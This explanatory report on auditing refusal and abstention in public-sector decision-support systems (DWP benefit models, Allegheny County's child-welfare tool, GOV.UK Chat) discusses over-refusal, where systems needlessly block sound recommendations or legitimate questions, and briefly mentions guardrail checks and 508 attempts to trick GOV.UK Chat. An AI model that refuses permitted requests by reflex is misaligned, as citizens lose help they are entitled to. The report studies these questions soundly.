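# Auditing AI decision-support systems in public services: do they refuse harmful recommendations, and for the right reasons?

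## What does it mean for a decision-support system to refuse a harmful recommendation?

A decision-support system is software that gives an official or a citizen a score, flag, draft or answer to act on. A person makes the final decision, at least formally, whereas in automated decision-making the software's output takes effect by itself. Public bodies use decision-support systems to choose which benefit claims to check, which reports of child neglect to investigate and what to tell someone who asks about tax. According to the OECD's *Unlocking the potential of trustworthy AI in social security*, these tools may influence eligibility, fraud detection and service delivery in social security, and badly chosen data can seriously harm individuals.

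A recommendation is harmful if following it would wrongly injure a person or deny them something they are due. A rule, a model or a person refuses a recommendation by withholding or rejecting it. In this report, "refusing" always means refusing a recommendation, although in a benefits office it usually means refusing to pay. For example, a caseworker who pays a claimant despite a fraud flag has refused the recommendation to stop the payment.

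### Three systems in use

Since May 2022, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a machine-learning model to score requests for advances of Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit, by their probability of fraud or error. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, describes the process. Requests that score above a threshold go to a caseworker, and payment pauses until the caseworker responds. The caseworker does not see the score or know whether the referral came from the model.

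DWP also runs Targeted Case Review, which reopens existing Universal Credit claims to look for incorrect payments. It selects the claims using simple rules or at random. The department is now testing a machine-learning model for that task too, according to the International Business Times UK article *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. DWP says staff will still make the decisions.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports about a child's welfare the county should investigate. The county says the model they use supports professional judgement and does not replace it (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) explains how the tool works. It uses administrative records to estimate the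 probability that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years, and converts that estimate into a score from 1 to 20. If the score is 18 or more and there is a child under 16 in the household, the default is to "screen in", which means to investigate. If the score is 12 or less and every child is aged seven or older, the default is to "screen out". Supervisors can override either default.

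GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers citizens' questions from the British government's published guidance. It became part of the GOV.UK app in May 2026, as the Government Digital Service announced in *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Software retrieves passages of guidance that match the question, and a language model then writes an answer from them. The answer is the recommendation, and a member of the public acts on it with no caseworker in between.

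### Four places where a recommendation can stop

A hypothetical claimant in a Targeted Case Review is entitled to her full payment. DWP has given her two weeks to provide evidence, but she has sent nothing because she is in hospital, and software now drafts a recommendation to suspend her payment. The software is hypothetical too. The National Audit Office found that DWP's staff take every decision that could affect a payment, and that they may pause a review when a claimant is in hospital. Four things could stop the draft recommendation before it harms her.

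With a **fixed rule**, somebody has written down in advance that the system must not recommend suspension while the record shows a hospital stay. The rule requires no estimates, and an auditor can read it. It works only if the hospital stay is in the record that the software consults. This is a limitation at DWP, where computer systems do not let staff see everything the department holds about a claimant. GOV.UK Chat has a blunter rule. It offers no translation, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*, because the government cannot yet guarantee accurate translations.

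**The model's own abstention.** No rule has fired, and the model estimates how likely it is that her claim is incorrect. Her recent earnings data are missing and the estimate is close to even, so the system passes the file to a caseworker without a recommendation. This is abstention, which means that the model withholds its output because it is too uncertain or lacks information. Researchers often use the word more broadly. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) applies it to any advice withheld because it would be unhelpful or harmful, including cases where the algorithm is unlikely to improve on human judgement. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which concerns AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools, a request for clarification also counts. GOV.UK Chat makes such requests. Its developers added clarifying questions for ambiguous cases after some pilot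 users phrased questions in ways that the chatbot could not answer with confidence (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026).

Suppose a decision-support model recommends suspending someone's benefit and a language model drafts the letter. Developers can train the language model to decline certain requests, and they can also add separate checks before and after it. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes one check that blocks inappropriate questions before the model writes anything and another that validates the finished answer. According to the technical documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, each check uses a further call to a language model to compare the text with a set of rules. The documentation lists personal information, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of content to exclude. A courteous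 and lawful letter that suspends the wrong person's benefit would pass such a check.

Dan Neidle, a tax expert, asked GOV.UK Chat whether a £1,000 rise on a salary of £99,000 would affect his eligibility for tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that the scheme has no upper income limit, according to LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice*. The limit is £100,000. The answer was not offensive or illegal, but a parent who relied on it could lose the entitlement. A harmful recommendation that the system lets through, like this one, is a missed refusal. The Government Digital Service had reported that its safeguards stopped all 508 attempts during the pilots to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate response, but those attempts came from hostile users, and Neidle asked an ordinary question.

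**The official's override.** The letter reaches an official, who rings the claimant's sister, learns about the hospital and decides against suspension. An override can draw on facts that aren't in any database, but it depends on the official having the time and confidence to disagree. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that county staff followed 61% of the tool's automatic screen-in recommendations between December 2016 and November 2018. This figure doesn't show whether staff were right to reject the other 39%.

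### Harm on both sides

A recommendation is harmful if it would deny someone something they have a right to under the law or the published rules. Stopping a fraudulent claim leaves the claimant worse off, but it is not harmful in this sense because they had no right to the payment. An auditor has to decide whether a recommendation is harmful without looking at what the system did.

Wrongful action is the more visible kind of harm. DWP has promised to correct the cases of 26,000 carers whose records wrongly showed overpayments of carer's allowance. It had pursued some of them for debt. The Public Accounts Committee of the British Parliament heard that finding everyone affected will take about two years and a review of 200,000 cases, according to WiredGov's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*. The errors came from flawed official guidance rather than software, so the case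 is evidence only about the scale of such harm.

People are also harmed when they don't get help they need. The same committee estimated that people missed about £3.7 billion in benefits in 2024–25 because they had not told DWP about a change in their circumstances, such as a worsening disability. No algorithm withheld that money either, but a system that could prompt a claim and doesn't adds to the total. In child protection, the decision whether to investigate carries both risks. Allegheny County's stated aims include fewer failures to detect danger and fewer intrusive investigations of families where maltreatment is unlikely. Before it had the tool, its staff investigated almost half of the lowest-risk reports and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones.

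Refusing can also cause harm. If the system refuses to recommend suspending a claim that is incorrect, the overpayment continues and the claimant builds up a debt. If a chatbot declines a question it could have answered well, the citizen waits on a telephone line or gives up. These are needless refusals, in which the system or the official refuses a sound recommendation or a legitimate request. Machine-learning researchers call this over-refusal. The Government Digital Service deliberately accepts some of it, because it considers a partial answer or none better than a misleading one when a question is out of scope or there is little guidance on it.

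Smaller harms are harder to classify. The National Audit Office found that 20% of the claims reviewed in 2024–25 were incorrect, so about 740,000 of that year's 924,000 completed reviews must have ended with nothing to correct. Those reviews were not necessarily harmful recommendations, since any checking system looks at some correct claims, and DWP picks a few at random to watch for new types of error. But reviews make demands on claimants, who risk suspension if they miss the two-week deadline, and evidence about those demands is only starting to appear. *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson, 2026) is the first empirical study of the scheme and draws on interviews with 22 claimants. An audit has to state whether it counts the review, the pause in payment or the suspension as the harm, because its figures depend on that choice.

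### A worked example

For example, a system might draft 1,000 recommendations to suspend a benefit, of which 200 would be wrongful because the claimant is entitled to the money. A refusal step, which could be any of the four mechanisms or all of them together, blocks 160 of the 200 wrongful recommendations and 80 of the 800 sound ones.

| | Wrongful | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 160 | 80 | 240 |
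| Issued | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Five figures follow.

- Missed refusals: 40 of the 200 wrongful recommendations get through, or 20%.
- Needless refusals: the step blocks 80 of the 800 sound ones, or 10%.
- Share of refusals that were right: 160 of 240, or 67%.
- Coverage, the share of cases in which the system issues a recommendation: 760 of 1,000, or 76%.
- Wrongful share of what the system issues: 40 of 760, or 5.3%. Without the refusal step it would have been 20%.

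The last figure depends on the wrongful share of the drafts (*w*), the missed-refusal rate (*m*) and the needless-refusal rate (*n*). The wrongful share of what the system issues is *wm* / (*wm* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *n*)), which here is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72), or 5.3%.

If a lottery replaced the refusal step and blocked 240 of the 1,000 drafts at random, it would stop, on average, 48 wrongful recommendations and 192 sound ones. Of the 760 the system still issued, 152 (20%) would be wrongful, the same share as before any blocking. Yet the refusal rate would be 24%, the same as with the working step. A step that blocked 240 sound drafts and no wrongful ones would also have a refusal rate of 24%, but it would raise the wrongful share of the remaining recommendations to 26%. A refusal rate alone is therefore not evidence of protection. The working step protects people because it stops 80% of the wrongful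 drafts and only 10% of the sound ones, whereas the lottery stops 24% of each.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) already compares its targeting with chance. It sends caseworkers a random sample of advance requests alongside those its model flags, and reports in *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) that the model is 2.9 times as effective as the sample at finding fraud. Fraud here means that a caseworker refused payment, which is a weaker standard than proof. The evidence on Targeted Case Review is less clear. Reviews found 20% of claims incorrect, against 24% in the random sample DWP draws for its annual statistics, so targeting appears to have done worse than chance. DWP replies that the two figures are hardly comparable, because the annual exercise counts any error of 10p or more while the reviews look for larger ones. Its equality analysis of October 2024 reports that targeting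 found more error, by about 12 percentage points. These figures do not settle which is right. They concern the choice of whom to flag, but a refusal step needs the same comparison with chance, using one definition of error.

Both error rates have to come from the same test. *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when autonomous AI agents should hold back, argues that benchmarks made up of safe requests cannot show how often a model goes ahead when it should have refused. In the example, a tester with only the 800 sound drafts would report 10% needless refusals and miss the 40 people who wrongly lose their benefit.

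Published figures for live systems tend to cover the answers a system gives, not the ones it withholds. GOV.UK Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope, and the Government Digital Service scores its answers as 90% accurate, often marking an answer down because it is incomplete. These figures correspond roughly to coverage and to the share of issued answers that are faulty. No comparable figure is available for the 12% of questions the chatbot doesn't answer. Its refusals are useful if most of the withheld answers would have been wrong, but no better than refusing at random if nine in ten would have been accurate, the same rate as for the answers it gives.

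The share of refusals that are right depends on the caseload as well as the refusal step. If only 50 of the 1,000 drafts were wrongful and the step's two error rates stayed the same, it would block 40 wrongful drafts and 95 sound ones, so only 30% of its refusals would be right. Arithmetic cannot determine whether 40 wrongful suspensions are worse than 80 needless refusals. Whoever sets the threshold for refusing makes that judgement about people's lives, knowingly or not.

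An audit has to establish that the system refuses, that its refusal criterion is valid, and that its refusals depend on whether the recommendation is harmful. Counting blocked drafts is enough to show that the system refuses, provided the test includes wrongful drafts. A criterion such as "do not suspend anyone who has had no fair chance to reply" is valid if the suspensions it rules out turn out, on investigation, to be wrongful. But a system with a valid stated criterion can respond to something else in practice. Suppose the refusal step in the example reacts only to the word "hospital", and 160 of the 240 files containing the word happen to belong to people who should keep their benefit. Every number in the table would stay the same, but a claimant who is at home and too ill to reply would get no protection, and a new form that says "inpatient" instead would disable the safeguard.

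## How is the line between recommending and refusing drawn?

Designers can write rules for when a system must refuse, or they can set a threshold on a model's estimate of risk. Allegheny County's child-welfare tool does both. Thresholds on its score set the defaults, but a fixed rule prevents the tool from defaulting to screening out any household with a child under seven.

### Fixed rules

Doctors often have to choose an antibiotic before a laboratory has identified the infection. Too narrow a drug may miss the bacterium, and a needlessly broad one encourages resistance. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) specifies software for this decision that either recommends a class of antibiotic or abstains. A benefits office that works from written rules could use the same structure.

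The software processes each case in a fixed order. It first checks that the required information is complete and consistent, and may abstain immediately if it is not. Clinical rules then identify candidate classes of antibiotic, and a separate layer of rules determines whether the software may recommend any of them. This layer includes stewardship constraints to prevent antibiotic overuse. They favour narrow-spectrum drugs, prohibit unjustified escalation and require an explicit justification for broader-spectrum drugs. The software drops any candidate that breaks a constraint, even if the clinical rules support it. It produces no ranking or confidence score, and identical inputs always give identical outputs.

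Every abstention belongs to one of five classes. The right-hand column below adds a hypothetical counterpart for a recommendation to suspend a benefit.

| Class of abstention | Condition in the antibiotic framework | Counterpart for a benefit suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Required clinical information is absent or incomplete | The file does not show whether the request for evidence reached the claimant |
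| Unknown or unquantified risk | The patient has a risk factor that the rules cannot assess | The claimant reports an illness that no rule covers |
| Conflicting signals | The inputs trigger incompatible rules | Earnings data support suspension, but a hospital record forbids it |
| Explicit exclusion | The case meets a listed exclusion criterion | The department has ruled out software recommendations for people in temporary housing |
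| Conservative ambiguity | Doubt remains although the other conditions allow a recommendation | Every check passes, but the notes on the file are unclear |

Exclusion rules cover situations that are outside the software's scope or too complex for its rules. When one applies, the software makes no recommendation and labels the output as an exclusion. This stops it from applying its rules to patients they weren't written for. "Conservative ambiguity" is harder to audit than the other classes because deterministic software needs a written test for ambiguity, and the definition doesn't include one.

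Gárate and colleagues count abstention as a correct output when its conditions hold. If every abstention counted as a failure, developers would be pressured to produce recommendations for cases their rules don't cover. Each test case therefore has an expected output, fixed in advance, which may be a particular class of antibiotic or an abstention. The main measure is the share of cases in which the software gives the expected output. Software that always abstained would score poorly, because some cases call for a recommendation.

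Nobody has tested the framework on real patients. The test cases are synthetic, each built to trigger one mechanism, and Gárate and colleagues do not report how often the software's outputs matched the expected ones, even for these cases. A perfect match would show only that the software follows its rules, not that the rules are right, because the same rules determine the expected outputs.

### Chow's rule

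A fixed rule refuses every case that meets its condition, however small the chance of harm. A scoring model estimates that chance, so its designers must decide how high it can be before the system refuses. The standard way to set that limit comes from the engineer C. K. Chow's 1970 work on pattern recognition.

Suppose that a harmful recommendation costs *C* and a refusal costs *c*. In the benefits example, *C* is the damage from a wrongful suspension, and *c* is the caseworker's time plus the delay. The model estimates a probability *p* that the drafted recommendation is harmful. Issuing it has an expected cost of *pC*, and refusing it costs *c* whether or not it was harmful. Refusing is cheaper when *pC* > *c*, which means when

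*p* > *c*/*C*.

If a wrongful suspension is ten times as bad as a refusal, the threshold is 0.10. Let *c* be the loss from a refusal. Issuing a draft with a 6% chance of being harmful has an expected loss of 0.6*c*, so the system should issue it. At 15% the expected loss is 1.5*c*, so it should refuse. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states the rule for any kind of error. A system should reject when the expected loss, given what is known about the case, exceeds the loss from rejection. If the two are equal, either choice is optimal.

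The simple version assumes that a sound recommendation has no cost or benefit. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), lists separate costs for correct predictions, mispredictions and rejections. If acting on a sound recommendation saves *c*, for example by stopping an overpayment, the expected cost of issuing a recommendation becomes *pC* − (1 − *p*)*c*. With *C* still ten times *c*, the threshold rises from 0.10 to 0.18. A department that quotes a threshold should therefore also say which costs it counted.

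*C* also varies between people. A claimant with savings may get through a month's suspension, but one without savings may lose her home. If the harm to her is 50 times the harm from a refusal, her threshold should be 0.02, and a single threshold of 0.10 for everyone would protect her too little.

Some systems set their threshold on uncertainty rather than the risk of harm. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses systems that withhold a prediction when its entropy is too high. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, peaks when the two possible outcomes are equally likely and falls symmetrically on either side, so a cutoff that starts to withhold predictions at a probability of 0.10 stops at 0.90. Such a system applies the same standard of certainty to recommending a suspension as to recommending that the claim continue, although a mistake in one direction may do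 far more damage.

### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities. A model is calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so about 6% of drafts scored 0.06 turn out to be harmful. Suppose instead that the true risk is always twice the predicted risk. The system issues a draft scored 0.06 because the score is below the threshold of 0.10, but it should have refused because the true risk is 0.12. It makes the same mistake with every draft scored between 0.05 and 0.10.

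If the department finds an error this regular, it can easily correct it by doubling the scores or halving the threshold. But neither correction changes the order in which the model ranks the drafts. If the model scores a wrongful suspension lower than a sound one, the two stay in the wrong order.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this distinction on a standard set of photographs in 100 categories. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method, improved the calibration of three neural networks but hardly improved their ability to separate correct answers from mistakes. Averaging five independently trained networks helped most, because it changed the order of the cases. Calibration therefore matters when a department derives its threshold from costs, but only the order matters if it refuses the riskiest 24% of drafts.

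### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Researchers call the error rate among issued recommendations the selective risk. In the earlier worked example, it was 5.3% at a coverage of 76%. Both figures depend on the threshold. An evaluator can vary the threshold and plot selective risk against coverage to get the risk-coverage curve described in *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026).

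The curve is easiest to read from right to left. At the right end, coverage is 100% and the curve's height is the error rate without abstention, 20% in the example. Further left, the system refuses more of the drafts it scores as risky, so the curve should fall. If the system refused at random, the curve would stay level at 20%. A curve that rises towards the left means the system is refusing sound drafts and keeping wrongful ones.

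A perfect ordering would place the 200 wrongful drafts last among the 1,000. At 90% coverage the system would then issue 800 sound drafts and 100 wrongful ones, a selective risk of 11%. At 80% coverage or less, the risk would be zero. The refusal step in the example therefore performs far better than chance but worse than a perfect ordering.

Rabanser and Papernot trace such shortfalls to five sources. Some harm cannot be predicted from the available data, as when a hospital stay is missing from the record. The model may be too simple, or it may rank cases badly. The test may include too few cases to measure the curve accurately. The fifth source combines imperfect training with changes in the population. Rabanser and Papernot count all errors as equally bad, so their analysis would need adapting for a service in which some wrongful suspensions do much more damage than others.

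Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which averages performance over all thresholds. The figures at the threshold a department actually uses are more informative, because two systems with the same area can perform differently at that threshold.

The curve also lets a department choose a threshold without measuring hardship and staff time on the same scale, which is difficult. Franc and colleagues describe two ways to do this. The department can cap selective risk and issue as many recommendations as the cap allows, or set a minimum coverage and minimize selective risk. They prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, a threshold on the risk of each case.

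A manager who decides only how many cases staff can review also determines how heavily the system weighs harm against refusal. If that decision results in a threshold of 0.02, the system treats a wrongful suspension as 50 times as bad as a refusal. If the caseload then grows while staff numbers stay the same, and the threshold rises to 0.20, the ratio falls to five. A cap on selective risk limits the average risk across the recommendations the system issues. Under a 5% cap, the system can still issue some recommendations with a risk well above 5%, as long as safer ones offset them.

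### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every refusal the same cost. In practice, a refused case goes to an official, who may also get it wrong. Suppose that the official, working alone, would wrongly suspend this claimant with probability *q*. Refusing then has an expected cost of *qC* + *c*, and it is worthwhile only if

*p* − *q* > *c*/*C*.

Suppose a draft has a 15% risk of harm and the cost ratio is again ten. If the official errs in 2% of such cases, the difference between the two rates is 0.13 and the system should hand the case over. If the official errs in 12%, the difference is only 0.03 and the system should issue its recommendation, even though it would refuse under Chow's simpler rule.

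Learning to defer penalises a model during training for its own error when it makes a prediction, and for the human's error when it hands the case over. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing human decisions into the cost function in this way. According to *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), a model with little data or capacity should gain most from learning to defer, because it can concentrate on the cases where the expert is less accurate and leave the rest to the expert.

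The method requires records of what officials decided and what the right decision would have been. These records are expensive. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) proposes a way to choose which cases to give an expert, so that developers need as few examples as possible to learn where the expert goes wrong. If the officials whose decisions were recorded leave or their workload doubles, *q* changes and the model's training is out of date.

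*Better Together?* (2025), a randomised field experiment in child protection, found that the effects of algorithmic support varied with the child's level of risk. This is some public-sector evidence that a model's value depends on the case, although the experiment did not test a model trained to defer.

Sargeant and colleagues question whether abstention, where the system hands uncertain cases to a human, improves decisions. It does so only if unaided human judgement is better in those cases, which they think is often an unwarranted assumption. For example, a judge is no better than the model at predicting whether someone will reoffend. They prefer to show the official the prediction with a warning that it is uncertain, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether this improves decisions in practice.

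### Abstention as a learned answer, and the records it leaves

A model can also learn abstention as one of its possible answers. The language model in Chandrasekaran (2026), *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, answers YES, NO or TBD, where TBD means that the evidence supports neither YES nor NO. Its training examples include cases labelled TBD, so it learns to recognise insufficient evidence instead of relying only on a confidence threshold.

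The data are pairs of English sentences, mostly from public collections for testing whether software can identify what follows from a text. The model must classify the first sentence as supporting the second (YES), contradicting it (NO) or leaving it open (TBD). For example, a manager who approved one new project may or may not have approved all of them, so the right answer is TBD. The training set had about 419,000 pairs, and the test set had 44,597.

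The model answered 82.6% of the test pairs correctly. The error counts in the paper allow the same calculations as in the benefits example:

- Missed refusals: 14,064 pairs called for TBD, and the model answered YES or NO to 2,872 of them, or 20.4%.
- Needless refusals: 30,533 pairs had a definite answer, and the model chose TBD for 2,878 of them, or 9.4%.
- Coverage: the model gave a definite answer to 68% of all pairs.
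- Selective risk: 16% of those definite answers were wrong.

The model was often confident when it failed to refuse. When it answered YES to a pair that should have been TBD, its average confidence was 0.74. In one such pair, the first sentence hinted only that "something will open up", and the model counted this as support for a possible job at a company.

Chandrasekaran compares the full model, which can answer YES, NO or TBD, with a version that has to answer YES or NO. On a combined score that runs from 0 to 1 and weights the three answers equally, the full model gets 0.83 and the forced version 0.49. Most of that difference follows from the set-up, since a model that cannot answer TBD scores zero on that class. Withholding the full model's least confident 10% of answers raised its score on the rest to 0.86, so a threshold still helps a model that has learned to abstain. The paper doesn't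 include a separately trained model that abstains by threshold alone, so it cannot show which method is better.

Its proposals for record-keeping are more directly useful to an auditor. For each decision, the system would record the input's identifier, the model version, the probability of each answer, the threshold in force, the version of the policy that set it, and the final answer. For example, the probabilities might be 0.62 for YES, 0.30 for TBD and 0.08 for NO, with a threshold of 0.70 for every answer. No answer reaches the threshold, so the system should fall back on TBD. If the recorded answer were YES, the auditor would know that the system had departed from its policy.

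With a full set of records, the auditor can replay past decisions at another threshold. At 0.60, the case above would have been a YES. By counting such cases, the auditor can find how many people a change of threshold would affect without retraining the model. The auditor can also use the threshold to work out how much worse a wrong answer is assumed to be than a deferral. A threshold of 0.70 allows up to a 30% chance of error, which under Chow's rule corresponds to treating a wrong answer as about 3.3 times as bad as a deferral. If the department says it regards wrongful suspension as a grave harm, the auditor can ask it to justify that ratio.

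This reconstruction is only as reliable as the probabilities. On a separate validation set, the model's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about three percentage points on average, but Chandrasekaran warns that users need to measure this again in every new domain. The model has been evaluated on sentence pairs, not in a public service. Its documentation is also incomplete, because the final data files do not preserve the source of each example.

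### Who bears the errors that remain

Abstention can reduce the overall error rate and still leave some groups worse off. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, chest X-rays, online comments and sentence pairs. They divided each dataset into groups by the correct answer and by an attribute that often accompanies it. Then they raised the confidence threshold below which the model abstains and measured accuracy in each group.

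Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more, but accuracy for the group that started lowest did not always rise. It fell when the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, and on three other datasets it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth dataset, which contained sentence pairs, it rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half of all pairs. The next-worst group improved from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

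This happened because the models made wrong predictions about these groups with high confidence. Doctors usually treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have the fluid but no tube, whose condition may be undiagnosed. A confidence threshold does not filter out these errors because the model's confidence is high.

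Abstaining when unsure can lower a model's accuracy. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, a model is right about 45 and wrong about 55. It is confident in 15 of its correct answers and 40 of its wrong ones. If it answers only when confident, its accuracy falls from 45% to 27%, because only 15 of its 55 answers are correct. Jones and colleagues prove more generally that, for symmetrical distributions of confidence that meet a technical condition, more abstention steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

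They also found a partial remedy in training models to do as well as possible on the worst-served group. Accuracy before abstention became similar across groups, and abstention then improved accuracy for all of them. This training requires data on each person's group, which public bodies often lack.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) examined income prediction on American data. Abstaining when the model was uncertain improved overall performance but left false-negative rates (the share of actual positives that the model misses) very unequal, with the largest gap, 0.4, between white men and Black women. Also rejecting predictions that appeared unfair made error rates nearly equal when the researchers set the model to reject more cases.

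*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) is more reassuring, but it measured refusal rates. It studied models that predict how pupils will answer maths questions and had them abstain on 20% of cases. The abstention rate was between 19% and 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. It rose with age, from 15–18% in Years 5 to 8 to 22–29% in Years 9 to 11, probably because older pupils face harder questions. Jones and colleagues instead measured errors among the answers that models issued, and these errors can differ widely between groups even when refusal rates are similar.

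Scores can also be calibrated overall but not within a group. Suppose 1,000 drafts all score 0.06, but the true risk is 0.04 for 750 of them and 0.12 for the other 250. The average risk is 0.06, so a calibration check on the whole population would not reveal the problem. With a refusal threshold of 0.10, the system should refuse the 250 higher-risk drafts, but it issues all 1,000. Sargeant and colleagues raise this possibility for predictions of reoffending, such as those from the software West Yorkshire Police use to grade people as low, medium or high risk. They suggest that models trained on aggregate data may misjudge women, whose offending is more often linked to violence or coercion against them, but they don't measure whether this happens.

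An audit by sex or ethnicity alone may miss such a group. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises existing abstention methods for overlooking smaller subgroups within the broad categories they check. But the more finely an auditor divides the population, the fewer cases remain in each group, and the less certain each error rate becomes.

### When the population changes

A threshold that worked well for last year's claimants may need to change. In the simplest case, harmful drafts become more common but look the same as before. If their share rises from 5% to 10%, low scores understate the risk by about half, as in the calibration example. The drafts are still ranked correctly, so the department can again restore the intended protection by lowering the threshold to about 0.05.

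Moving the threshold doesn't help if the meaning of the data changes. For example, a gap in reported earnings may once have been a good sign of an incorrect claim. After a large employer changes its software, the same gap may appear in the files of people who are fully entitled to their benefit. The model then ranks their cases wrongly, and no threshold separates the sound drafts from the wrongful ones.

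Rabanser and Papernot observed this kind of failure in image classifiers. They distorted photographs to increasing degrees, and also tested a cancer-detection model on tissue images from a hospital system that had not supplied its training data. Performance fell further below the ideal curve as the distortion increased, and the new hospital's images also widened the gap. The models were wrong with high confidence, so abstention no longer removed the difficult cases. Benefit claims differ from images, but a public body that buys a model developed elsewhere is in a similar position to the new hospital.

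One safeguard is to refuse cases that differ too much from the training data. Hendrickx and colleagues call this novelty rejection, and contrast it with ambiguity rejection, which covers cases where the model's features are not enough to determine the right answer. A novelty check can run as a separate filter before the scoring model, so a department can add one to a system it already owns. The check would catch a claimant whose combination of circumstances is not in the training data, but it would miss the employer's software change, because that data already includes gaps in reported earnings.

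Fixed rules also go out of date. The antibiotic software would keep applying its rules after clinical policy changed, until somebody rewrote them. Its labelled abstentions might provide some warning, since a sudden rise in "missing inputs" suggests that the incoming data have changed. With a scoring model, there may be no such warning. If the scores stay the same while the true risk behind them doubles, the system keeps refusing the same share of cases, and a department that monitors only its refusal rate will see no change.

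## How are refusal criteria checked against real harm?

A department that refuses the same share of recommendations every month may be refusing the wrong ones. An auditor needs evidence from outside the system to determine whether the department's refusal criterion is valid. The auditor can check whether the criterion covers the harms named in law and policy, whether independent experts apply it the same way, and whether it predicts harm that later occurs. A criterion that passes one of these checks may still fail another.

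### Coverage of the harms in law and policy

The coverage check needs no outcome data. The auditor lists the harms that the department must avoid under the law and its own policies, and writes beside each one the refusal criterion that should prevent it. This can expose harms that no criterion covers. For example, a rule against recommending suspension during a recorded hospital stay does not protect a claimant whose letter went to an old address, or one who sent evidence that nobody has read, however accurately the system applies the rule.

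A criterion can also apply too late to prevent harm. DWP told the National Audit Office that it tries to consider all the information before suspending a more vulnerable claimant's benefit. That protects people from a wrongful suspension, but a review can harm them before anyone considers suspending their benefit. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports one claimant's account of repeated reviews, which she says DWP carried out despite knowing her history of suicidal thoughts. DWP staff who are worried about a claimant's welfare can make a "warm-up call" before requesting evidence. We can't tell from one account how often that safeguard fails, but the account does identify a harm that auditors should check for.

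### Agreement between experts

Two people can read "no fair chance to reply" differently. To measure this, the auditor gives the same files to two experts, who work separately and do not see the system's output. Suppose they judge 100 drafted suspensions as follows.

| | Expert B refuses | Expert B issues | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A refuses | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Expert A issues | 5 | 70 | 75 |
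| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 85 files, but some of that agreement would occur by chance. If A refused a random 25% of files and B a random 20%, both would refuse about 5 files and both would issue about 60, so they would agree on 65. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the experts actually fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.

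A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Many researchers consider 0.57 moderate agreement, although no cutoff suits every purpose.

Kappa also depends on how common refusals are. Suppose that in another batch of 100 files each expert refuses five, and both refuse two of the same files. They now agree on 94 files, up from 85, but chance alone would produce agreement on about 90.5, so kappa falls to 0.37. An auditor should therefore publish the full table as well as the kappa.

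Files on which the experts disagree, like the 15 in the first batch, are often more useful than the statistic. A may think a message in a claimant's online account is not fair notice to someone who rarely goes online, while B thinks it is. The department can reword the criterion to settle that point, then test the new version with other experts on new files. It should choose the experts carefully, because two of its own decision-makers may share an assumption that a welfare-rights adviser would reject.

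Perfect agreement does not make a criterion valid. If a criterion requires officials to divide someone's quarterly wages by 13 to calculate her weekly earnings, they will all get the same answer and kappa will be 1, but the answer will be wrong for anyone who worked only part of the quarter.

### Proxy labels

To test whether a criterion predicts harm, the auditor needs a record of who was harmed. Administrative databases rarely have one, so developers use a proxy label, which is a substitute that the database does contain. Allegheny County's child-welfare model predicts court-ordered removal from home, which stands in for danger to the child. DWP judges its model for Universal Credit advances by whether a caseworker refuses payment, which stands in for fraud. Both labels are decisions by officials, so they include the officials' mistakes.

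A well-known failure of a proxy label comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that selected patients for a programme of extra care. The software was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but its developers had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care. It automatically identified patients for the programme if their predicted costs were in the top 3%.

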